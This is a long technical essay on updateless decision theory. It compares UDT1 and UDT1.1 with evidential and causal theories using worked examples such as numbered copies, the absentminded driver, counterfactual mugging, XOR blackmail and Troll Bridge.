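Dai's argument treats implication as all or nothing. Under logical conditioning, the module has a prior over the four ways in which the two runs could turn out. On input 1 the outputs score

A: 20 × P(A, B) / [P(A, A) + P(A, B)]

B: 20 × P(B, A) / [P(B, A) + P(B, B)]

and the formulas for input 2 are analogous. Three priors give these scores:

| P(A, A) | P(A, B) | P(B, A) | P(B, B) | Input 1: A, B | Input 2: A, B | Copies choose |
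|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | the same option |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 17.5, 10 | 10, 17.5 | A and B |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10, 2.5 | 10, 2.5 | A and A |

With equal probabilities, every output scores 10. If S breaks ties the same way on both inputs, the copies match and get nothing. When the prior leans strongly towards (A, B), each copy prefers its part of that pair by 17.5 to 10, and UDT1 succeeds. The last row has no ties, but the copies still fail because each expects the other to choose B and so chooses A.

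For UDT1 to choose (A, B) without relying on ties, the ratio of P(A, B) to P(B, A) must exceed both the ratio of P(A, A) to P(B, B) and its inverse. A prior that treats the copies alike gives (A, B) and (B, A) the same probability, so their ratio is 1. A number and its inverse can't both be less than 1, so the copies choose the same output unless there is a tie. This is Dai's symmetry argument in terms of probabilities, and it holds for any strength of correlation the module assigns between the copies.

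Nesov thought Dai's assumption of symmetry was unjustified. The inputs "1" and "2" are different, and the module's probabilities depend on what it can prove with limited resources, so implementation details could skew them slightly towards one answer. Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that did.

Nesov is right that a small imbalance can be enough. If (A, B) has probability 0.26, (B, A) has 0.24 and the matching pairs have 0.25 each, copy 1 prefers A by 10.2 to 9.8, and copy 2 prefers B by the same margin. But the same implementation details could also make one matching pair more likely than the other, and if this second imbalance is larger, both copies choose the same option. Nesov shows that UDT1 can succeed but gives no reason to expect it to.

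UDT1.1 succeeds with all of these priors because it supposes a complete input-output map, so how likely the program was to implement that map doesn't matter. UDT1 supposes only one output, so it averages over the maps that contain that output, weighting each by its probability. In the last row of the table, this average leads both copies to choose A.

### A module that holds the other copy fixed

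The 2009 algorithm does not specify the module, so Dai's counterexample shows only that UDT1 fails with some modules. McAllister used this freedom to construct one with which UDT1 succeeds. For each input and output, it gives a single history probability 1:

| Input | Output | History | Joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (A, B) | 20 |
| 1 | B | (B, B) | 0 |
| 2 | A | (A, A) | 0 |
| 2 | B | (A, B) | 20 |

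Copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. In one statement of the module, the third row mistakenly gives (B, B) as what happens if copy 2 outputs A, although copy 2 outputs B in that history. The entry should be (A, A), as it is in another version of McAllister's comment. Both histories have a utility of 0, so the mistake doesn't affect the choice.

Nesov called the construction cheating because McAllister had chosen the right strategies and then attributed them to the module. One could use the same method to "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice in any problem.

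McAllister responded with three conditions on the module that don't mention which choices win. First, the module should assign probability 1 to a single history for each output. Second, the agent should get the utility it expects from the output it chooses. Third, if someone changed the output of one run by surgery and left everything else alone, the resulting history should be the one the module gives for that output. Checking the cases shows that only the module above and its mirror image meet all three conditions. The copies choose B and A with the mirror image, and they succeed with either module.

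This answers Nesov's objection better than the bare construction does, but not fully. Somebody still has to choose between the two modules, and McAllister suggested an arbitrary rule such as alphabetical order. That rule plays the same role as the tie-break between (A, B) and (B, A) in UDT1.1. Nesov also thought that a module should be a general method for estimating mathematical probabilities, not something a programmer picks for each game. He thought nothing in the problem would justify such a method in assigning certainty to either answer. McAllister was not optimistic that the conditions would be enough in other games.

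The condition about surgery is effectively a logical intervention. McAllister explained the second row by imagining changing the first run's output to B while the second run still returns B. This holds the other copy's output fixed, and no single prior can produce the whole table by conditioning. Suppose one did, and gave each output on each input a positive probability. In the first row, if copy 1 outputs A, the history is certainly (A, B), so (A, A) has probability 0. By the second row, (B, A) also has probability 0. Those are the only two histories in which copy 2 outputs A, so that output has probability 0, which contradicts the assumption.

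Conditioning can give almost the same table, though. Suppose the agent expects (A, B) but thinks that each copy has a 1% chance of departing from it, independently of the other. Copy 1 then values A at 19.8 and B at 0.2, and copy 2 values B at 19.8 and A at 0.2. As the chance of departure shrinks to zero, the conditional probabilities approach McAllister's entries. Taylor's repair for acts of probability zero allows conditional expectations that are limits of this kind, so it would admit the module itself. An evidential agent can hold the other copy fixed, but only if it believes that the copies' departures are independent.

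If it believes something else, the two readings can give different results. Take this prior:

| | Copy 2 outputs A | Copy 2 outputs B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 outputs A | 0.0001 | 0.9699 |
| Copy 1 outputs B | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The agent is almost 98% confident that the copies will differ. It also thinks that copy 2 hardly ever outputs A unless copy 1 outputs B. If copy 2 conditions on its own output, it values A at 19.8 and B at 19.6, so it chooses A. Copy 1 also chooses A, and they get nothing. If copy 2 sets its own output and leaves copy 1's probabilities unchanged, it values A at 0.6 and B at 19.4, so it chooses B. Copy 1 still chooses A, and they get 20.

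In other problems, conditioning does better. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again after learning that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. They observe that UDT1 can choose red if its prior makes it probable that its other run will choose red.

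Whether it does so also depends on how the agent treats the other run when it supposes an output. Let the prior give two reds a probability of 0.8, two greens 0.1, and each mixed pair 0.05. An agent that conditions on its output values green at 10 × 0.1/0.15, or about $6.67, and red at 5 × 0.8/0.85, or about $4.71, so it presses green both times. An agent that sets one output and holds the other run fixed values green at 10 × 0.15 = $1.50 and red at 5 × 0.85 = $4.25, so it presses red both times and gets half as much. UDT1.1 presses green with either method because it compares two greens with two reds directly.

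### The evidential reading of each version

For UDT1, then, the claim that the module works by conditioning has some content even if one ignores what the agent believes. The conditional probabilities for different inputs must be consistent with a single prior, and McAllister's are not. The earlier proof that any module can be written as conditioning covered only a single input, where the possible outputs exclude one another. With several inputs, S(1) = A and S(2) = B can both be true, so the priors that the proof constructs for each input may be incompatible.

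A program implements exactly one input-output map, so maps are mutually exclusive, just as single outputs are. The proof therefore also applies to UDT1.1, with weights on maps instead of outputs, for any module and any number of inputs.

So the evidential reading has the least content under the formula for the version that best fits Dai's later description of UDT, in which the act is a whole policy. As with a single input, the reading rules something out only if the prior has to match the agent's own beliefs.

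The two readings also differ less in UDT1.1. When the world contains nothing but runs of S, as with the numbered copies and the coloured buttons, supposing a complete map determines what every run returns, so conditioning and intervention must give the same result. They still differ over programs that predict S without running it, such as Omega's rule of thumb in counterfactual mugging, because the map alone doesn't determine what those programs do.

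Dai's counterexample is therefore not evidence against conditioning. An agent that intervenes on single outputs has the same trouble with the first and last priors in the table for the numbered copies. When it assigns equal probabilities, it values every output at 10. When it expects both copies to choose B, it values A at 16 and B at 4 on both inputs. Dai suspected that timeless decision theory had the same bug, but said he didn't understand it well enough to be sure. The published formula for FDT sets only the output for the observation the agent has received, so the same question arises for FDT. Slepnev later complained that FDT had gone back to UDT1 in this respect.

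### Are the copies choosing between equilibria?

Eight years before UDT1.1, Dai's *SSA and game theory* (2002) treated two copies of one person as players in a game. Each copy chooses option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy it is. If the first copy chooses option 1, the person wins a good television; otherwise she wins a worse one. If the second copy chooses option 1, she wins a stereo; otherwise she wins the good television. She prefers the good television and the stereo to two televisions.

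Both copies choosing option 1 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing its choice alone. Depending on the exact utilities, both choosing option 2 may be another. Dai said that the copies could coordinate on the better equilibrium, ahead of time or implicitly. UDT1 can do this without help because neither copy knows which one it is, so both have the same input and must return the same output. The program only has to compare what happens if both choose option 1 with what happens if both choose option 2.

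UDT1.1 makes a difference only when the copies have different inputs, and people disagree about what it adds there. In a discussion of decision theory and game theory, one participant argued that UDT1.1 chooses among equilibria. The best overall map is always an equilibrium between an agent's copies, so ranking maps means picking the best equilibrium. Slepnev thought UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable, and offered two games to show the difference.

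In both games, Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. In the first game, they each win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. This game has two equilibria, but Slepnev said UDT1 can solve it. In the second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, yet Slepnev said this game requires UDT1.1.

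He had in mind the proof-based version of UDT, in which UDT1 looks for proofs of statements such as "if all my instances that receive this observation take this action, the utility is 500". If the experimenter tells Alice to press button 1 and Bob to press button 2, Alice can't easily prove any such statement about obeying, because her payoff also depends on what the program does when the instruction is to press button 2. UDT1.1 looks for proofs about complete maps, and it can easily prove that the map "always obey" leads to 500.

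The other participant was thinking of a module that gives probabilities, and couldn't see why the game should be hard. Obeying looked better unless one thought that it made the other player less likely to obey. The case for obeying is stronger than that. Let p be the probability that the other player obeys if this one does, and q the probability that the other player obeys if this one doesn't. Then

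obey: 500p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 400p

disobey: 100q

Obeying is worth at least 100 and disobeying at most 100. They tie only if p is 0 and q is 1, meaning each player is certain to do the opposite of the other. Otherwise UDT1 obeys, whether p and q come from conditioning or from intervention. A proof-based agent could do nearly as well if it looked for proofs of upper and lower bounds on its payoff instead of exact values.

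In Slepnev's other game, Alice and Bob have different inputs if their memories or rooms differ in any way, because Dai counts everything the agent remembers and perceives as part of the input. UDT1 then needs probabilities for the other player's choice. If the choices are independent and the chance that the other player presses button 2 is below one third, button 1 has the higher expected payoff. The game then has the same structure as the choice between red and green buttons, with payoffs 20 times as large. Demski and colleagues note that their agent would always press green if its two choices were indistinguishable to it. UDT1 can be sure of solving Slepnev's game only under the same condition.

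The participant who favoured equilibrium selection also suggested that UDT1 with a tie-breaking rule is basically UDT1.1. Slepnev replied that all decision theories need such a rule. He proposed a variant of the numbered copies in which both prefer (A, B) to (B, A), so that the best map is unique, and said that UDT1 still couldn't solve it because there is no obvious proof to find. Whether UDT1 fails here again depends on the module. Suppose that (A, B) is worth 20, (B, A) is worth 10, and the module assigns equal probability to all four pairs. Copy 1 then values A at 10 and B at 5, and copy 2 values B at 10 and A at 5, so they choose (A, B) and UDT1 succeeds.

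Slepnev granted that the difference might become less clear with probabilities involved, and thought one would have to formalise the module to find out. In the cases calculated here, UDT1.1 does both things the participants described. Pressing red twice is an equilibrium, since changing only one choice would lose the $5, so an agent that moves from red to green has selected a better equilibrium. But when both numbered copies choose A, either could gain by switching, so they are not in equilibrium. UDT1.1 lets them reach an equilibrium in which the program's choices are definite.

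### Deciding without a complete map

UDT1.1 solves these problems by considering every map, which is rarely possible. Suppose an agent acts five times, with two actions to choose from each time, and sees one of two observations between actions. It could act after any of 31 observation histories, so there are 2^31 maps, or about 2.1 billion. If it acts ten times, there are 1,023 histories, and the number of maps has 308 digits. McAllister pointed out that if the agent has no upper bound on the length of its inputs, there are infinitely many maps, and a brute-force search for the best one never ends.

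Demski and colleagues prefer UDT1 partly for this reason. They think that realistic agents have to do new work in new situations, so an agent should be able to trust its later choices without predicting them. UDT1 considers one choice at a time while remaining uncertain about the others. But to show that a UDT1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, they have to rule out coordination failures by assumption. They assume that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, taken on its own, is at least as good as the agent's own action in that situation.

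They say this prevents the agent from getting stuck with choices that are best one at a time but worse overall. It excludes the prior with which the numbered copies expect (B, B) and choose A, but it still allows the prior with equal probabilities, where each individual output scores 10 and a shared tie-break leaves the copies with nothing. Demski and colleagues also give a proof with weaker coordination assumptions, but it requires the agent to estimate the value of its best choice accurately before it knows which choice that is.

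A series of LessWrong posts from 2024 proposes an intermediate version called UDT1.01. The series criticizes UDT1.1 for the computation it requires and for relying on what the agent knows at the start, when it knows least. A complete description of how the world reacts to every possible map would contain even more numbers than there are maps, and UDT1.1 puts all of this into the prior with no account of how anyone could learn it. Also, if the prior gives enough weight to a world that rewards one exact map and punishes any departure from it, no later observation can make the agent depart from that map.

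Another reason applies even to an agent with plenty of computing power. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, calls an observation plannable if the agent could decide in advance how to react to it, and unplanned if the agent can't or didn't. Choosing a good map takes long calculations, such as estimating the expected utility of each option. The results affect what the agent does, so they are observations too. The agent could add them to the map as further inputs, but choosing the larger map would take more calculations with unplanned results, so the agent can't plan its reaction to everything that influences its plan.

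The proposed method starts from the agent's best guess about its own behaviour in every situation. It estimates how expected utility, as judged in advance, would change if the agent became slightly more likely to take each action in its present situation, and then simply takes the action with the greatest improvement. In an example called the Surprise Game, the agent can accept a safe payoff of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 for fighting an unprepared monster and 0 for fighting a prepared one, and the probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability p that the agent fights. The expected utility is

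0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4. An agent that thinks it has less than a 1/4 chance of fighting will fight, and one that thinks it has more than a 1/4 chance will take the safe payoff. If it learns to predict itself well over many such decisions, its estimate should settle near 1/4.

UDT1.01 applies the same idea to the choice of which algorithm to run after each plannable observation. It adds up an action's effects on the future, on the past through predictors, and on other branches, and corrects for mistakes that an earlier version of the agent expected it to make. The series argues that, by the agent's own estimates, mixing in a little UDT1.01 after any plannable observation is at least as good as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. The argument needs strong assumptions, and the method doesn't work if one simply plugs in a logical inductor.

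This method starts closer to McAllister's module than to conditioning, since it changes the agent's behaviour in one situation and holds its expected behaviour elsewhere fixed. That also limits how well it can coordinate the numbered copies. If copy 2 chooses A with probability y, making copy 1 more likely to choose A changes the joint utility at a rate of 20(1 − 2y). When y is one half, the rate is zero, so the method gives no guidance. If each copy has a 0.4 chance of choosing A, the method recommends A to both, so their choices match.

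One reader of the series had thought that UDT by definition computes the best overall map. Dai replied by quoting his 2010 explanation of why the original algorithm does not.

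## Whether an evidential theory that updates gives the same choices

EDT as usually stated conditions on what the agent has observed, and UDT does not. So UDT pays in counterfactual mugging, while an agent that updates on "heads" ignores the tails case and refuses. But the agent can ignore the tails case only if nobody in it receives "heads". If Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent on "heads", the copy receives it too, so an agent that has just received "heads" could be either the copy or the one Omega is asking for money.

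To update in this position, the agent needs a rule for dividing its confidence among its instances. An instance is a point in a possible history where something runs the agent's algorithm on the agent's current input. The self-sampling assumption (SSA), in its narrowest version, gives each history that contains an instance its ordinary share of the probability and divides that share equally among the instances in it. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives every instance the full probability of its history and then rescales the total to 1, which favours histories with many instances.

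Counterfactual mugging then has one instance on each run, so either rule gives each run a probability of one half. If the agent cares about the final balance even when it is the copy, EDT values paying at ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = 5,050 and refusing at 100. UDT1 assigns the same values when the predictor is perfect. The EDT agent therefore pays even though it has updated on "heads". If that worked in general, an evidential theorist could make the same choices as UDT and still update.

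### The absentminded driver

The standard test case comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he takes neither exit, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He can randomise, continuing with the same probability p at each intersection.

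Before he sets out, this plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is greatest at p = 2/3, with a value of 4/3. UDT1 reaches this answer directly if its outputs can be probabilities, because the program gets the same input at both intersections. The LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* presents it as a solution that professional decision theorists had missed.

A driver who updates can talk himself out of the plan. He reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so under SIA he is at the first with probability 3/5. Suppose he keeps this probability fixed and assumes that whatever he now decides will also apply at the other intersection. Continuing with probability p then seems to be worth

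3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

The expected payoff is greatest at p = 1/3, where it is 9/5, compared with 8/5 for the original plan. The driver would change his mind although he has learned nothing, since he always knew that he would reach an intersection.

SSA removes the conflict for an evidential driver. Dai said he couldn't see how to apply the combination to this problem, and Oesterheld worked it out for him in the comments on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a 2019 post by Demski. Given p, the driver's probabilities are:

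| History | Payoff | He is at the first intersection | He is at the second intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first exit | 0 | 1 − p | – |
| Takes the second exit | 4 | p(1 − p)/2 | p(1 − p)/2 |
| Takes neither | 1 | p²/2 | p²/2 |

Multiplying each probability by the payoff in its row and adding the results gives 4p(1 − p) + p², which is 4p − 3p² again. The two expressions agree for every p, so the driver also values inferior plans correctly. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, found the same match and concluded that the paradox depends on SIA-style beliefs.

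The reason applies beyond this example. SSA divides a history's probability among n instances, and the expected utility adds the n shares back together. Conditioning on the observation also divides the probabilities by the probability of making that observation at least once. What the agent does after an observation can't affect whether it makes that observation, so this divisor is the same for every act and doesn't change the ranking. The histories that conditioning removes contain no instance with the observation, so the act makes no difference to them either. Dai called the splitting and re-adding a null operation. Oesterheld agreed that it had no mathematical point, and said its only purpose was to produce a version of EDT with the self-locating beliefs people expect it to have.

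### Why a causal agent needs SIA

A causal driver doesn't treat his present choice as settling what he does at the other intersection. Let q be the probability with which he expects to continue there. Under SIA he is at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + q) and at the second with probability q/(1 + q), so

exit: 4q / (1 + q)

continue: [4(1 − q) + q + q] / (1 + q) = (4 − 2q) / (1 + q)

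Continuing is better when q is below 2/3, exiting is better when q is above 2/3, and both are worth 8/5 when q = 2/3. A driver who expects to follow the best plan therefore has no reason to depart from it, but he also has no positive reason to follow it, since every act is worth 8/5 to him. CDT with SIA thus makes 2/3 a stable point but doesn't recommend it over the alternatives.

This result holds for other payoffs too. The advantage of continuing is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), where the numerator is the slope of the plan's value, 4p − 3p², at p = q, and the divisor is the number of intersections he expects to reach. A causal agent considers the effect of changing one instance's choice, and SIA gives each instance its full weight, so the advantage they calculate is proportional to the rate at which the plan's value changes with p.

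An evidential agent already counts the choices of all its instances, so if it also gives more weight to histories with many instances, it counts them twice. Schwarz calculates that EDT with SIA values a plan at (8p − 6p²)/(p + 1), which is greatest near p = 0.53. CDT with SSA makes the opposite mistake, and his equations put its stable point near 0.74. The four combinations compare as follows, with each plan's value before the trip in brackets:

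| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.67 (1.333) | 0.53 (1.275) |
| CDT | 0.74 (1.316) | 0.67 (1.333) |

Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet on which the wrong combination can lose money. A fair coin determines whether an agent reaches a decision point once or twice, and the agent can't tell the visits apart. At each visit someone offers a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin gave one visit and loses $1 if it gave two. Before the flip, the expected value of always accepting is ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 2 = −$0.45. A causal agent with SSA gives each coin result a probability of one half, considers only the present bet, and accepts for an expected gain of 5 cents. An evidential agent with SSA refuses because it counts the losses at both visits. A causal agent with SIA also refuses, since it gives one visit a probability of only one third, which makes the present bet worth −$0.30. Multiplying this by the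 expected number of visits, 1.5, gives −$0.45 again.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs later used Dutch books to argue that causal theorists should use SIA-style reasoning and evidential theorists should use SSA-style reasoning. So self-locating probabilities that look wrong under one decision theory may be right under the other.

### Stable plans that are not the best

In Dai's variant of the driver problem, the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0 and the motel is worth 2. Continuing with probability p is worth

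(1 − p) + 2p² = 1 − p + 2p²

in advance. Always continuing is clearly best, with a value of 2. But suppose a causal driver with SIA expects always to exit. He is then certain that he is at the first intersection. If he continues, he expects to exit at the second and get 0, so he exits now and gets 1. Always exiting is stable although it is worth half as much as the best plan. Even p = 1/4 is stable, because exiting and continuing are then both worth 0.8, and this is the worst plan of all, with a value of 0.875 in advance.

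EDT with SSA ranks the plans by 1 − p + 2p² and so continues. UDT1 does the same, since one output determines the choice at both intersections. Dai thought the example showed that CDT with SIA was "philosophically/intuitively crazy".

A causal theorist can answer that the driver should have chosen a plan before leaving. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that the original problem is a paradox. According to Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), the three hold that the driver controls only his action at the present intersection and has to coordinate his actions at the planning stage. A driver who planned to continue would indeed have no reason to exit. But Dai's program has no planning stage, only its input and its own calculation, so whatever selects the good plan has to be part of the decision theory.

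Dai offered the variant as an objection to Demski's proposal in *CDT=EDT=UDT*. Demski had started from a result of Taylor's about environments in which the agent has no memory and acts only on its current observation, and any predictor works by running the agent. In these environments, every policy that is best in advance is stable for CDT with SIA. Oesterheld had an analogous result for EDT with SSA. Demski proposed that CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA, and UDT1 coincide in this setting. He thought only UDT1.1 added the ability to coordinate on the best policy.

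One attraction of the proposal was how it handled transparent boxes. Omega simulates an agent that sees $1,000 in a large box and $100 in a small one. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, Omega presents the real agent with the same full boxes. Otherwise, it leaves the real agent's large box empty. An agent that sees the money and is sure it is real has to give taking both boxes a probability of zero, because Omega is never wrong. An agent that thinks it might be in the simulation can give both acts a positive probability, which keeps its conditional probabilities well defined, and it can see that taking both would leave the real agent's large box empty.

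Dai replied that the three theories differ in how much they coordinate. CDT with SIA can't coordinate even instances that make the same observation, as his variant shows. EDT with SSA can coordinate those, but not instances that make different observations. UDT1 probably can coordinate the latter in some cases, though others seem to need UDT1.1. He therefore ranked UDT1 first, EDT with SSA second and CDT with SIA third. Demski agreed and edited the post to say that the equation was incorrect. He has since added that he no longer endorses the post's direction, though he still endorses most of its specific observations.

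The proposal also left logical updatelessness unsolved. Demski noted that a logical inductor has no natural way to represent uncertainty about what it has calculated, so it can't treat a calculation as something that might have happened in Omega's simulation.

### The theorem behind the ranking

Game theorists have proved the lower part of Dai's ranking. Piccione and Rubinstein described both belief rules in 1997, calling the SIA-like rule "consistent" and the SSA-like one "Z-consistent". They proved that any plan that is best in advance is stable for an agent who uses consistent beliefs and treats its other instances' behaviour as fixed. In the same journal issue, Grove and Halpern observed that under Z-consistent beliefs, a plan has the same value at an intersection as it has in advance.

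In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) state the full relation, which they credit to a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. A policy that is best in advance is always stable for EDT with the SSA-like rule, and any policy stable for that combination is also stable for CDT with the SIA-like rule. Neither implication holds in reverse. Besides forgetful drivers, Tewolde and colleagues also mean the setting to cover several copies of one program, or a program that somebody simulates before dealing with it.

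One of their examples separates all three. An agent chooses among L, C and R on one observation and between X and Y on another. Let l and r be the probabilities of L and R, and x and y those of X and Y. The expected utility is

5lrx + ry.

An agent that always chooses C and X gets 0. This is stable for CDT with SIA, because a payoff of 5 requires both an L and an R, and changing a single choice can't produce both. EDT with SSA changes every choice on the same observation together, so it moves to L and R with probability ½ each and gets 5/4. But if the agent starts from always choosing R and Y, it gets 1, and no change on one observation alone improves on that, so EDT with SSA stays there. An agent that ranks whole policies would instead choose the one that gets 5/4.

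Finding the best policy is computationally hard in general, so computer scientists have a reason to use the weakest of the three conditions. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the stable policies for CDT with the SIA-like rule are exactly the points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum, so methods that follow the slope of expected utility can search for them. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the evidential and causal conditions to games with several players and finds that a causal equilibrium always exists. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) also handles absentminded agents with CDT and a belief rule that fits it. These are good reasons for choosing an algorithm, but they aren't evidence about which theory of rational choice is correct.

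The upper part of Dai's ranking is less certain because it depends on UDT1's module. In the problem with red and green buttons, EDT with SSA holds the agent's behaviour on the other observation fixed, so an agent that expects to press red twice keeps pressing red. With the prior used earlier, UDT1 avoids this only if its module conditions, and with some priors for the numbered copies it fails even then. Dai's claim that UDT1 can coordinate across observations is most plausible if the module works evidentially, as he intended.

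The match with prior expected utility holds for an EDT agent that keeps its behaviour on other observations fixed, and such an agent ignores some of its evidence. If two observations are mirror images of each other, what the agent does on one is evidence about what it would do on the other. But Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a set of bets on which an updating agent that uses this evidence is sure to lose, whichever of the two belief rules it follows. An agent that ranked whole input-output maps in advance would not accept the set, since refusing every bet is one of the maps and loses nothing. An EDT agent that uses all its evidence therefore has a reason to stop updating.

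### Predictors that run no copy

Even an exact match doesn't show whether UDT's module is evidential or causal. The best plan for the driver is what EDT with SSA recommends, but it is also stable for CDT with SIA, so if the first agreement were a sign that UDT is evidential, a similar argument would make it causal. The driver problem also contains only runs of the program on a single input, so conditioning and intervention can't differ there.

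The two readings lead to different choices when Omega uses a rule of thumb and runs no copy of the agent. Nobody on the tails run then receives "heads", so an EDT agent that updates refuses to pay, while UDT1 pays if its module conditions on the earlier table.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether an agent could treat itself as a possible simulation even when there is none. They describe each predictor by a dependence function, which gives the probability of each prediction for any policy the agent might have. In this version of counterfactual mugging, if the agent pays with probability z, Omega predicts payment with probability 0.1 + 0.8z. Omega would behave the same way if it ran a copy of the agent 80% of the time and tossed a coin otherwise. The agent can reason as though that were so. It expects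 half an instance on the heads run and 0.4 of an instance on the tails run, so under SIA it is the copy with probability 4/9. For a causal agent, paying then gains

4/9 × 10,000 − 5/9 × 100 ≈ $4,389,

and it pays. Multiplying by the expected number of instances, 0.9, gives 3,950, which is exactly the difference between the 4,550 and the 600 that UDT1 calculated by conditioning.

Cooper and colleagues show that whenever the dependence function is differentiable, there is a suitable assignment of self-locating beliefs under which CDT can follow any policy that is best in advance. But for some functions with jumps, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs always makes CDT compatible with the best policy.

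But the method needs the dependence function to calculate how likely the agent is to be a simulation, and that function contains the disputed numbers. If S and the rule of thumb agree only because both depend on a third mathematical fact, an evidential theorist will still use 0.1 + 0.8z as the function. Someone who intervenes on the output will use 0.42 for every z, give no credence to being a simulation, and refuse to pay. Cooper and colleagues state that they use an evidential notion of what is best in advance. Self-locating beliefs can therefore reproduce what UDT1 does with p and q, but the module still has to supply p and q.

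## Cases where conditioning and intervention recommend different acts

Textbook EDT and functional decision theory differ in several ways at once, so a problem on which they disagree may show nothing about conditioning. In August 2021 Garrabrant separated the differences, in a conversation published as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. An agent can identify itself with one physical object or with an algorithm that may run in many places. It can judge its options by everything it knows or by a prior. It can also evaluate an option either by conditioning on it or by intervening on it. These choices are independent, so together they give eight theories. Textbook EDT and CDT both take the physical view and update on observations. The four theories that take the algorithmic view are:

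| | Updates on observations | Does not update |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | an evidential form of TDT | evidential UDT |
| Intervenes | TDT | FDT |

FDT here means the version with a causal-style graph. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said in the same conversation that he thought the FDT paper was meant to leave open the choice between conditioning and intervention, and that it used intervention because that seemed easier to explain. Demski wanted to divide the algorithmic view further, by whether an agent chooses an act for all its instances, as UDT1 does, or a whole policy, as UDT1.1 does.

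The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked for a case in which FDT and updateless EDT give different verdicts. Many familiar objections to EDT don't provide one, because EDT's answer changes once it stops updating. An example is XOR blackmail, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. There is a rumour that an agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking her for $1,000. It sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't.

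After the letter arrives, an EDT agent expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. But suppose she ranks policies by a prior that gives termites a probability of 1%. Her policy is no evidence about termites, only about whether she will get a letter, so the two policies are worth

pay: −0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10,990

refuse: −0.01 × 1,000,000 = −10,000

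and she refuses, as an FDT agent does.

### The smoking lesion

Nick Beckstead suggested the smoking lesion. Suppose a lesion inclines people to smoke and always causes cancer, and an agent values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100. If the lesion has a probability of 0.3 given that she smokes and 0.1 given that she doesn't, conditioning gives expected values of −29 for smoking and −10 for abstaining. Intervention leaves the probability of the lesion unchanged, so smoking is better by 1.

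Demski replied that EDT and CDT recommend the same act in this problem. The usual argument for this is the tickle defence. If the lesion works through a craving that the agent can notice, she learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking, so EDT also recommends smoking.

The statistics in the problem are also suspicious. If everyone in the population followed EDT, and EDT recommended abstaining, the lesion couldn't be making anyone smoke. Smoking would then not be evidence of the lesion, so EDT would have no reason to recommend abstaining.

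Garrabrant thought the tickle defence covers updateless Bayesian agents in general. He said one has to "cheat" to make the two updateless theories disagree, by giving the agent "weird non-Bayesian epistemics". He added that all agents unfortunately have such epistemics, so this doesn't settle the matter. Demski's candidate for a real disagreement relies on the fact that no consistent reasoner of the relevant kind can prove its own logic consistent.

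### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found the result, which Demski (2019) presented as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason. In the first version, a reason counts as dumb if Peano arithmetic (PA), the system in which the agent reasons, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, the stream 0, and the explosion −10.

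Like Slepnev's proof-based agent, this one takes the act with the highest provable utility. If it finds no proof that favours crossing, it takes the stream. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It must have found a proof that crossing leads to something better. PA then proves two incompatible payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. But PA also proves that the agent does cross, because this follows from the agent's code and the proof that made it cross. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

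So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that crossing leads to −10. The agent finds the proof and takes the stream.

It is understandable that this agent avoids the bridge. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so the agent could never have proved the bridge safe. Demski objects to the agent's reason for not crossing, which is that it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion, when it should be unsure what would happen.

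An agent that weighs risks should be able to cross. The agent now assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves and chooses the act with the higher expected utility, conditional on taking that act. It also plays chicken by taking any act that has probability zero, and it breaks ties by not crossing. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that crossing had probability zero.

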